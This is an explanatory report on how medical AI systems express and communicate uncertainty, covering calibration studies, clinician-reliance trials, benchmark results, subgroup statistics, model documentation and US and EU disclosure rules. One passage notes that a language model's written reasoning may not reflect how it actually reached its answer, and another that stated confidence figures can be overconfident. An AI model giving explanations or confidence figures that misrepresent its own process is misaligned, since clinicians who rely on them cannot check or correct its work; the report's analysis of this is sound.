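Software can calculate a confidence score for a language model's diagnosis from the model's token probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The most likely cause is", it might give "pneumonia" 62 percent, "heart" (the start of "heart failure") 25 percent and "acute" 8 percent. The software multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that name the diagnosis. Here "pneumonia" is a single token, so its confidence score is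 62 percent.

A confidence score based on token probabilities, the probabilities a language model assigns to the words or parts of words it writes, depends partly on wording. The word "acute" could begin "acute heart failure" or "acute bronchitis", so its probability is not the probability of either diagnosis. Any probability given to "chest infection" lowers that of "pneumonia", although a doctor might treat the two alike. If the model first writes out reasoning that favours pneumonia, the word "pneumonia" at the end will have a probability near 100 percent, because hardly anything else could follow. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that token probabilities also become less reliable after developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a standard step for commercial chatbots. A hospital can use this method only if the supplier reveals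 the probabilities.

The doctor or the software can ask the model for its answer, followed by the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that the answer is right. Earlier work cited by Senoglu and colleagues found better calibration when the answer comes first. This method works with any model and takes almost no extra work. But the number is also generated text, and a model may write "90%" mainly because people who sound sure write such numbers. The number is also ambiguous, because the woman could have both pneumonia and worsening heart failure. A 90 percent chance that she has pneumonia differs from a 90 percent chance that pneumonia is the main cause of her breathlessness.

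**Agreement between repeated answers.** The software asks the same question ten times, with the model's randomness setting high enough for its answers to vary. It then groups the answers by meaning, usually with the help of a second model, and counts each group:

| Answers in ten runs | Grouped by meaning |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia (4), chest infection (1), lower respiratory infection (1) | Chest infection: 6 |
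| Acute heart failure (2), decompensated heart failure (1) | Heart failure: 3 |
| Pulmonary embolism (1) | Pulmonary embolism: 1 |

The runs produced six different wordings, the most common appearing in 40 percent of runs, but only three different meanings, the most common appearing in 60 percent. The entropy formula used earlier for ensembles, extended to several diagnoses, gives 2.3 bits for the wordings and 1.3 bits for the meanings. A system that compared only the words would therefore make the model look much less certain than it is.

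Somebody has to decide which answers count as having the same meaning, and the right grouping depends on the clinical decision. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics may group bronchitis and pneumonia together as "chest infection", but one deciding whether to admit the patient needs to keep them separate. Ten runs also take more time and money than one. Above all, comparing the answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the woman stopped taking her diuretic last week and the question doesn't mention it, the model may wrongly answer "pneumonia" all ten times.

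**Checking against sources.** Many systems look up guidelines or papers before they answer, then cite them. A person or a second model can split the answer into separate claims, check each against the cited passage, and mark it as supported, contradicted or absent from the source. Of the four methods, this is the best for catching an invented dose or a nonexistent guideline.

Citing guidelines gives much weaker support for a diagnosis. A guideline can confirm that pneumonia often causes cough and fever, but not that a particular patient has it, so every cited claim could be correct and the diagnosis still wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) evaluated an assistant that draws on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations. The researchers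 had chosen difficult cases, but the result shows that a system can have good sources and still misdiagnose.

For this patient, the token score is 62 percent, the stated number is 90 percent, and the agreement between runs is 60 percent. None of these is a probability of pneumonia until somebody has recalibrated it on past patients, as described earlier.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

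Senoglu and colleagues measured the confidence that two small open models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, stated when answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. Both are far less capable than the leading commercial models of 2026, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to how those would perform. The results do show how stated confidence can be wrong and how training can help.

Without further training, MedGemma was badly overconfident. On the hardest set of questions, it was right 24 percent of the time, and its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was 0.66. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged close to 90 percent.

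The researchers then trained the models to state their confidence more accurately. They asked each question in four versions, combining either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or a reshuffled set that included new wrong options. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence. Training penalized the squared gap between the stated confidence and this target. For example, a model that was right in four runs out of ten but stated 90 percent had a penalty of (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25. A second penalty discouraged extreme numbers. A third applied when confidence and accuracy did not change by the same amount between versions, such as when the black image replaced the real one. This third penalty matters because a model that states the same confidence with a black image as with an X-ray isn't basing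 that confidence on the X-ray.

The table shows the results for MedGemma. The AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Question set | Accuracy before training | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (easiest) | 71% | 0.15 and 0.18 | 0.63 and 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 46% | 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.53 and 0.64 |
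| MedXpertQA (hardest) | 24% | 0.66 and 0.18 | 0.49 and 0.51 |

On the hardest questions, calibration error fell by more than two thirds, but the model's confidence scores did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.51 is no better than guessing). The model had learned to give lower scores to all its answers. A clinician would rightly trust all of them less but could not tell from the scores which ones to reject.

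By contrast, on the easiest questions, which came from the collection used for training, calibration error rose slightly, but the stated confidence became very good at picking out errors. A rival method that combines answers to several differently worded prompts had a calibration error of only 0.05 on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.69. Its calibration error was low largely because it gave most answers a confidence near the model's average accuracy. A hospital should ask suppliers for both calibration error and AUROC, because a system with a low calibration error may still show roughly the same confidence for every patient.

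Asking a model the same question several times did not always improve its calibration. One method that generates several answers per question and averages their stated confidence had a worse average calibration error than asking once (0.55 versus 0.42).

A hospital can adapt the black-image test to written questions by deleting the decisive fact from a case, such as the fever, and asking the model again. If the model's stated confidence stays at 90 percent, the number isn't worth displaying.

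### When one AI system reads another's uncertainty

Language models increasingly get some of the facts in their answers from specialist models, such as one that reads X-rays. Such a system is often called an agent, because it can call on other tools and recommend next steps. If the specialist model is unsure, the agent has to take this into account, or clinicians who read the answer won't know about the uncertainty.

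Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, tested whether an agent could decide when to accept an X-ray model's result and when to ask for a check, such as a radiologist's second reading or a CT scan. They trained the X-ray model to detect eight findings on chest X-rays and estimated its uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs per image. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then received the results for 500 patients and had to make this choice for each finding.

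The agent received the same information in two forms. The first was the raw figures, meaning the prediction, its spread over the 30 runs and a note on which spreads were typical. The second was a flag marked "elevated risk" or "normal", which a simple statistical formula had calculated from those figures. The agent requested a check on 63 percent of the X-ray model's errors with the raw figures and 79 percent with the flag. Among the less certain half of the findings, the share where it accepted a wrong result fell from 8.5 percent with the raw figures to 2.7 percent with the flag.

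Most of the benefit seems to have come from the flag, not from the Bayesian uncertainty credited in the title. The uncertainty estimate raised the AUROC for detecting errors only from 0.74 to 0.77. With a flag calculated from the prediction alone, with no uncertainty estimate, the agent also caught 11 percentage points more errors than it did with the raw predictions.

The improvement required more checks, which the agent requested for 84 percent of uncertain findings instead of 66 percent. It took 18 extra checks per 100 uncertain findings to avoid about six wrong results, or roughly three for each error avoided. That may be worthwhile when the check is a second reading, but may not be when it is a CT scan. No clinicians took part, so the experiment is a reason for a hospital to set the agent's thresholds in advance rather than leave it to interpret raw figures, but not a reason to show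 clinicians only a flag.

### A short answer, a list or step-by-step reasoning

A written answer can also convey doubt without a number, by listing alternatives or setting out the reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested these formats on 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw text from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

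| What radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Accuracy of the AI itself | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% for the first on the list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

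The ranges depend on whether the AI's explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the AI's mistakes, and that a list of five may look so complete that they stop considering other possibilities.

The table only partly supports the first conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They also agreed with the AI's correct diagnoses 94 percent of the time when its reasoning was wrong and 91 percent when the reasoning was right, which is hard to explain if they were checking the reasoning closely. Part of the advantage may be that the AI was right in more cases when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for this. But in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong,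 they did about equally well with the reasoning (94 percent) and the list (96 percent).

The warning about lists deserves more weight, although it also rests on few cases. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, compared with four for the reasoning, and radiologists might have got the extra cases wrong anyway. Still, radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses 63 to 80 percent of the time, which is a lot. A list that always has five entries doesn't show how uncertain the model is, and the result fits the earlier finding by Cresswell and colleagues that people do worse with lists of fixed length than with lists that grow as the model becomes less certain.

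A language model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, which makes them a poor way to check it.

### How much good advice clinicians use

Three other trials measured how clinicians' decisions change when they have written advice.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 physicians, mostly kidney specialists, gave up to three diagnoses for each of a series of difficult written cases. Physicians without AI included the right diagnosis in 37.2 percent of cases, compared with 57.5 percent for those who saw a prepared suggestion from GPT-5 after their first answer and 77.1 percent for GPT-5 alone. When the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right,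 the physician corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases (48 percent), though this was far above the 10 percent switching rate among the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues.

The trial is good evidence of under-reliance but weak evidence that over-reliance is rare. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But 25.4 percent of all first answers in the AI group were right, which is also about 69 answers if the group supplied half of the total. The 69 therefore probably include answers on which GPT-5 was right too, where nobody could have been misled.

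The AI group's 25.4 percent before the suggestion is also well below the 37.2 percent that physicians without AI achieved on similar cases. Perhaps people try less hard on a first answer when they know help is coming. If so, comparing the AI group's answers before and after the suggestion would exaggerate the benefit, and the 20-percentage-point gap between the two groups is the fairer measure.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' answers before and after they received advice from GPT-4. Fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and possible heart trouble, answered four questions, saw or requested the advice, and could then change their answers. Average scores rose from 47 to 65 percent among those whose patient was a white man and from 63 to 80 percent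 among those whose patient was a Black woman. Every physician got the advice, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the answers rather than from the advice itself. The trial also used only one patient's case, which is a narrow basis for general claims.

One case in the trial shows how a single answer can hide a model's uncertainty. On the first question, only 12 percent of the physicians initially chose the right answer, to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62 percent wanted a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 consistently gave the right answer during the study, but when Goh and colleagues put the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. A physician who asked once and got that fluent reply would have had a dangerous mistake confirmed. Repeating the question ten times would have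 shown that the model's answers varied.

Cusacovich and colleagues tested an assistant based on GPT-4o under the conditions closest to an ordinary consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors spoke with simulated patients. In some consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 62.3 percent of consultations without the assistant and 74.6 percent with it. At least one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

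The assistant also ran in the consultations where doctors had no help, but those doctors couldn't see its suggestions. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent), compared with 19 of 47 (40 percent) for doctors who couldn't. Most of the 29 errors would therefore probably have happened without the assistant. The difference of about 17 percentage points could be due to chance, but it's large enough to worry about.

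Accuracy rose most in the hardest quarter of cases, by about 44 percentage points, and fell by about 8 points in the easiest quarter. Both figures are exaggerated because the researchers defined difficulty by how often unaided doctors got a case right, and some cases will have looked hard or easy by chance. It would still make sense for an assistant to withhold its advice when the diagnosis is plain, if it can identify those cases.

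### Why ignoring a correct answer now costs more

The harm from under-reliance depends on how often the system is right when the clinician is wrong, and this now happens much more often. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its MAI-DxO system, in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system solved 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians solved 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement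 came from the underlying models rather than from Microsoft's own software.

Only the system would be right in at least 47 of 100 hard cases, even if it also solved every case that the physicians solved. If physicians corrected their errors at the rate seen in the nephrology trial, about 25 of those 47 patients would still have a wrong diagnosis after the system had shown the right one. For hard diagnoses, it is no longer safe to assume that a system is barely better than its users and that a doctor who ignores it therefore does little harm.

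*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a simulation in which the system being tested starts with a short summary of a case and requests more information from a second program, which answers from the full case report. If the report doesn't contain a requested test, the second program makes up a realistic result. A third program grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 counts as correct. This leaves out patients who forget things or contradict themselves, and tests that come back late or not at all. The hard cases come from published reports, in which somebody had already established the diagnosis and written up the evidence. The physicians in the study were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send many such patients to a specialist or a team. Nobody was treated, so we can't tell from the scores whether patients would have done better.

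Another 2026 study in *Science*, summarized in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), found that OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency department cases. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's assessments of actual patients with those of physicians in a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

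The main gap in these results for clinicians, however, is that a score of 83 percent doesn't show which cases make up the other 17 percent.

### What a written answer should state

A useful answer to the question about the breathless woman might look like this:

> **Pneumonia is most likely (about 60%)**, but worsening heart failure (30%) and a pulmonary embolism (10%) are also possible. Her cough and temperature of 37.9°C support pneumonia, but the temperature is only slightly raised, and her known heart failure could explain the breathlessness. Information is missing on her oxygen level, leg swelling and any change in her medicines. Has she stopped or missed her diuretic? If so, heart failure becomes more likely than pneumonia. When this system gave its first diagnosis a chance of 50–70%, it was right in 41 of 70 patients checked at this hospital.

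If the hospital has not checked the percentages, the answer should say "6 of 10 repeated answers gave pneumonia" or give no number. Instead of always listing five diagnoses, it should leave out unlikely ones unless they would be dangerous to miss, such as the embolism. The evidence against the leading diagnosis gives the doctor something to check at the bedside, unlike a polished argument in its favour.

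The line on missing facts may be the most valuable, because it can correct an error that all ten runs share. Models can be prompted to write it. Lange and colleagues built a framework called BODHI that prompts a model to seek context before committing to an answer. In tests on written cases, it raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8 percent to 97 percent, and another's from zero to about 74 percent, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. As with missing measurements, the question should appear only when the reply could change what the doctor does.

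Any claim about treatment needs a link to the exact passage that supports it and the date of the guideline, so that a doctor can check a dose in seconds. If no diagnosis stands out because important facts are missing, the answer should open with that statement and a question about those facts, and leave out treatment advice.

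## Reporting the limits of the data and what the rules require

Every measure of uncertainty depends on the data behind it. A pneumonia model tested only on adults can be well calibrated for adults, but its score for a six-year-old will look just as reliable on the screen. Clinicians can account for this gap in testing only if they know about it. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, writes that the accuracy, fairness and risks of AI tools are "often unknown or not communicated to providers".

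### What to report about the data

| Subject | What to state | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the training data | Numbers by age, sex, ethnicity, hospital and severity of illness, and which groups are absent | Staff use the model on kinds of patient it has never met |
| Labels | Who or what decided that each past patient had the condition | The model predicts something other than the disease |
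| Missing values | How often each input was missing and what replaced it | A guess looks like a measurement |
| Test sites | Which hospitals tested the model, and whether any of them had no part in building it | Accuracy drops unexpectedly at a new hospital |
| Dates | The period the data cover and the date of the current version | The model reflects outdated practice |
| Subgroup performance | Cases caught and missed in each group, with a margin of error | A good average hides a badly served group |
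| Unsuitable uses | Patients, settings and decisions for which nobody should use the model | A tool for sorting a queue ends up ruling out disease |

Missing groups are easy to overlook in a table of the patients who were included. A hospital can find them by comparing the supplier's table with its own admissions. It should also ask which cases the developers excluded. Suppose they started with 10,000 X-rays, discarded 2,000 that were blurred or had no clear diagnosis, and reported 90 percent accuracy on the other 8,000. If the model is right on only 70 percent of the discarded images, its accuracy on all 10,000 is 86 percent.

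Some limits of the data come from gaps in medical knowledge. Software that helps doctors interpret a cancer patient's genetic variants draws on public databases such as ClinVar. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) reports that these databases have important gaps for rare variants and under-represented populations. A better language model can't fill them, because nobody has done the laboratory studies. When a patient has an unstudied variant, it is more honest to report that nobody has studied it than to report "no evidence of harm".

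The dates of the training data matter because medicine changes. A model of breathlessness trained on patients from 2015 to 2019 had no Covid-19 cases to learn from. US hospitals also switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, so a label built from codes may have a slightly different meaning before and after the switch.

A statement of unsuitable uses has to be specific enough for a doctor to act on, such as "Do not use a low score to rule out pneumonia in transplant patients, because the test included only 12 of them." "Not a substitute for clinical judgement" is too general, because it would apply to any medical AI product.

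### A label that measured the wrong thing

A model can pass every test and still do harm if its labels, the answers developers supply for past patients, measure the wrong thing.

The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The programmes were meant for the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Sagona, Dai and colleagues explain in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (2025) that the US health system spends less on Black patients even when their health is worse. The algorithm therefore gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients.

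At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Diagnoses in medical records might undercount illness in people who see doctors less often, but the researchers found the same pattern in blood pressure readings and blood tests.

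Overall accuracy hid all this because the algorithm predicted costs well. Comparing predicted and actual costs by race would not have exposed the problem either, since the two matched well for both groups. An ensemble would not have helped, because all its networks would have learned to predict cost.

The researchers found the problem by checking a second outcome, comparing how ill patients with the same score were. A hospital can do this with any model whose label is a stand-in for what clinicians care about. For example, an antibiotic prescription is a stand-in for infection, and a return to the same hospital is a stand-in for getting worse, though it misses patients who went to a different hospital. The fix was fairly simple in this case. When the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a mix of health and cost, their measure of bias fell by 84 percent.

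The first question to ask a supplier is what exactly counted as a positive case. The answer should be as specific as "a sepsis billing code at discharge" rather than just "sepsis."

### How much a subgroup figure can show

Suppose a pneumonia model catches 320 of 400 cases in one group of patients and 32 of 40 in another. Its sensitivity is 80 percent in both, but the second figure is much less certain. The 95 percent interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, is about 76 to 84 percent for the first group and 65 to 90 percent for the second. In the second group, the model could be missing anywhere from about one case in ten to one in three.

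A common way to calculate the interval is the Wilson method:

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of patients with the condition, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 32 of 40 cases detected, the centre is 77.4 percent and the margin is 12.1 percentage points.

The margin of error for each patient group depends mainly on how many ill patients are tested. If 5 percent of breathless patients have pneumonia, a hospital has to test about 800 people to get 40 cases. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 cases, or 5,000 people. Checking calibration takes even more data per group, but Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, rightly recommends it, because a model can overstate risk in one group and understate it in another.

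A hospital can decide in advance on the lowest sensitivity it will accept and compare the whole interval with it. In this invented example, the minimum is 70 percent:

| Age group | Cases caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | No cases in the test | – | – | Not tested |
| 5 to 17 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% | Too few to judge |
| 18 to 74 | 320 of 400 | 80% | 76–84% | Meets the minimum |
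| 75 to 89 | 96 of 160 | 60% | 52–67% | Below the minimum |
| 90 and over | 32 of 40 | 80% | 65–90% | Too few to judge |
| All ages | 456 of 610 | 75% | 71–78% | Meets the minimum |

The model's overall figure passes, although the model misses four in ten cases among patients aged 75 to 89. Its sensitivity is 80 percent in three groups, but only one group has enough cases to support a conclusion.

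Reports often state that a model showed "no significant difference" between groups, which can mean only that one group was small. If the model had detected 28 of the 40 cases in the oldest group, its sensitivity there would be 70 percent, 10 points lower than for adults under 75. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about 25 points worse to 5 points better. The difference isn't statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes gaps large enough to alarm geriatricians.

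The opposite mistake is to search through many groups until the model seems to perform poorly in one. Even if a model works equally well for 20 separate groups, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will differ significantly from the rest by luck. Naming the important groups before the test and checking surprising results on new patients both reduce this problem.

### How to report a group that is too small

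Leaving a small group out of the table is the worst choice, because readers will assume that the average applies to it. Merging it with a neighbouring group can also mislead. If the hospital combined everyone aged 75 and over, it would report 128 of 200 cases, or 64 percent, and readers would not see that the model may work better in the very old than in those a little younger.

It is better to give the count, the interval and an instruction:

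> Among patients aged 90 and over, the system caught 32 of 40 pneumonia cases (80 percent, plausible range 65 to 90). Forty cases are too few to tell whether the system meets our minimum of 70 percent. The absence of an alert is not a reason to rule out pneumonia in these patients. We will update the 80 percent figure in June 2027.

Exact counts may identify patients in very small groups, so the report can give "fewer than 10 cases, too few to judge" instead. Kelly acknowledges that groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as older women from one ethnic minority, may be too small to analyse. To enlarge these groups, several hospitals can pool their cases, or one hospital can combine cases from several years. Both methods take time. They also assume that the model behaves the same way across the pooled data, so the report should also give the counts for each hospital or year.

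### Cards, labels and recommendations on datasets

Several organizations have designed standard documents for this information, and they suit different readers.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document with nine sections, including intended use, training data, test data and ethical considerations. Their main contribution was to ask for results by group and by combinations of groups, with some measure of uncertainty. The format was for machine learning in general, so it has no specific section for clinical matters such as what a nurse should do after an alert.

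A team at Duke University created the Model Facts label. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a sepsis model. The one-page label is like the leaflet in a box of medicine, with sections on how the model works, how to use it and when not to use it. It reports test results mainly by setting, such as past patients at the same hospital or patients elsewhere, rather than by patient group.

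The Coalition for Health AI, a US association of health systems, technology companies and others, publishes the Applied Model Card. The card's fields follow the federal rule on health records described below, and it adds sections for measures of usefulness, fairness and safety. This makes it the most convenient of the four for a purchasing committee. But the supplier fills it in, and a complete card doesn't prove that anyone has checked it.

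STANDING Together covers datasets rather than finished models. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) sets out its 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting a dataset and 11 on using one. Data holders should state which groups are present or missing, and how staff recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. Those who build or test a model should name in advance the groups at risk of harm and report results for those groups.

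| Document | Best reader | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers and technical reviewers | Results by group and combination of groups | Not designed for clinical use |
| Model Facts label | Clinicians | One page, with directions and warnings | Less room for subgroup results |
| Applied Model Card | Purchasing and safety committees | Standard fields make products easier to compare | Suppliers report on themselves |
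| STANDING Together | Dataset owners and developers | Shows who is missing before a model exists | Does not describe the finished model |

A hospital could reasonably ask the supplier for a detailed card for the people who decide whether to buy, and then write its own one-page label with warnings and local figures for a clinician on a night shift. It would take an experiment to find out whether the label changes that clinician's decisions.

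### What research papers should report

A hospital that wants more information than a card provides will turn to published studies. Three guidelines, each for a different kind of study, set out what authors should report.

TRIPOD+AI, by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. Its 27 items include performance estimates with confidence intervals, both overall and for key subgroups, and any steps the developers took to make the model fair. Authors should also explain how users should handle poor or missing inputs once the model is in use, an explanation many papers leave out.

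STARD-AI (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is a 40-item reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as a test of software that looks for fractures. Authors should report the precision of their accuracy estimates and explain how they handled indeterminate results, such as cases where the system withheld its prediction. The guideline also adds items on the data, and on bias and fairness.

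DECIDE-AI, by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), applies to small early trials with real patients and staff. Of the reporting guidelines, it focuses most on users' reliance on the system. Authors should report how often users departed from the system's recommendations and why, and whether the recommendations changed users' minds. They should also report errors and malfunctions, and results for any subgroups they chose in advance.

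These guidelines cover how a study is reported, so a paper can follow every item and still describe a poor study. They also deal mostly with uncertainty about average performance. Readers still need the calibration and error-detection results described earlier to judge the model's confidence in a single prediction.

### What cleared devices disclose

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices in the United States, including much AI software, and publishes summaries for most of the devices it allows on the market. Several research teams have found large gaps in these summaries.

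In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the only reported tests used previously collected data. Of the 130 device summaries, 93 reported no test at more than one site, 59 gave no sample size, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

Three years later, a larger audit by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), also found large gaps in the documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6 percent reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 81.6 percent did not give the patients' ages. Fewer than half contained detailed results of performance studies.

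*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on 17 items, such as the source of the training data and the accuracy achieved. The average score was 3.3. It rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021.

These audits cover only what the public can read. A manufacturer may have given the FDA subgroup results that never reached the summary, so their absence doesn't prove that nobody did the test. But without those results, a hospital can't use FDA clearance as evidence that a device works for its older patients or on its scanners. The hospital can ask the manufacturer for the full test report and consider any refusal when evaluating the device.

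### What the FDA expects

The FDA's expectations depend on whether software counts as a medical device. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommended that manufacturers tell users about the model's training data, its performance, including in relevant subgroups, and its known limitations, and it included an example model card. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and the agency issues drafts only for comment, so a purchaser should check the agency's website for a final version before citing the guidance to a supplier.

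In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software from being classed as a medical device if it meets four criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, explains that one criterion is that the software does not analyse a medical image or signal. A program that marks fractures on X-rays is therefore still a device, but one that works from blood results and notes may be exempt.

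The fourth criterion matters most for communicating uncertainty. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The FDA changed its interpretation of these criteria when it replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026. FDA slides show that the agency reissued the new guidance on January 29. Covington notes that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that were not in the law. That version recommended that software describe its data and validation in plain language and point out missing or unexpected values for the patient. Purchasers can still ask for both.

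The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians can check a recommendation for themselves, but the FDA does not review exempt software before sale to see whether they can.

### The US rule that ends on December 28, 2026

The most detailed disclosure requirement for predictive tools built into hospital records came from another part of government, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies records software. The office has wide reach because Medicare programmes require certified software. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, cited a 2021 survey in which 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of physicians had certified software.

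Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, summarizes these attributes, which include who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

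Both duties still apply in early December 2026 but are due to end in about three weeks. In December 2025, the office proposed to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The final version, HTI-5, cuts only 14, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it still removes the source attributes for predictive tools, the duty to keep them up to date and the risk management requirements. GAO, the government's auditor, reported to Congress in *Department of Health and Human Services* that the rule was published on October 28, 2026, and takes effect on December 28, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, 2027.

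ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce burdens on developers and give them more time to work on what health care providers need. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole package of changes, not just the cards.

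A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the committees that buy and oversee software. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label.

The critics have the stronger argument. Low use at the bedside is good evidence that clinicians need a shorter document, but it reveals little about the needs of a purchasing committee, which may read a card once and rely on it for years. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools inside hospital records fall outside the FDA's device review, so the office was partly relying on the FDA to do a job it doesn't do for those tools.

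The rule against discrimination still requires health care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which decision-support tools use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. From December 28, a hospital will still have to seek this information, but certification rules will no longer require its records supplier to provide it.

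### What the EU AI Act will require

European law is moving towards more disclosure, though later than first planned. Two articles of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, cover what users must know about high-risk systems.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that help users interpret the system's output. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it may endanger health or safety. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups of people and relevant facts about the training and test data. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

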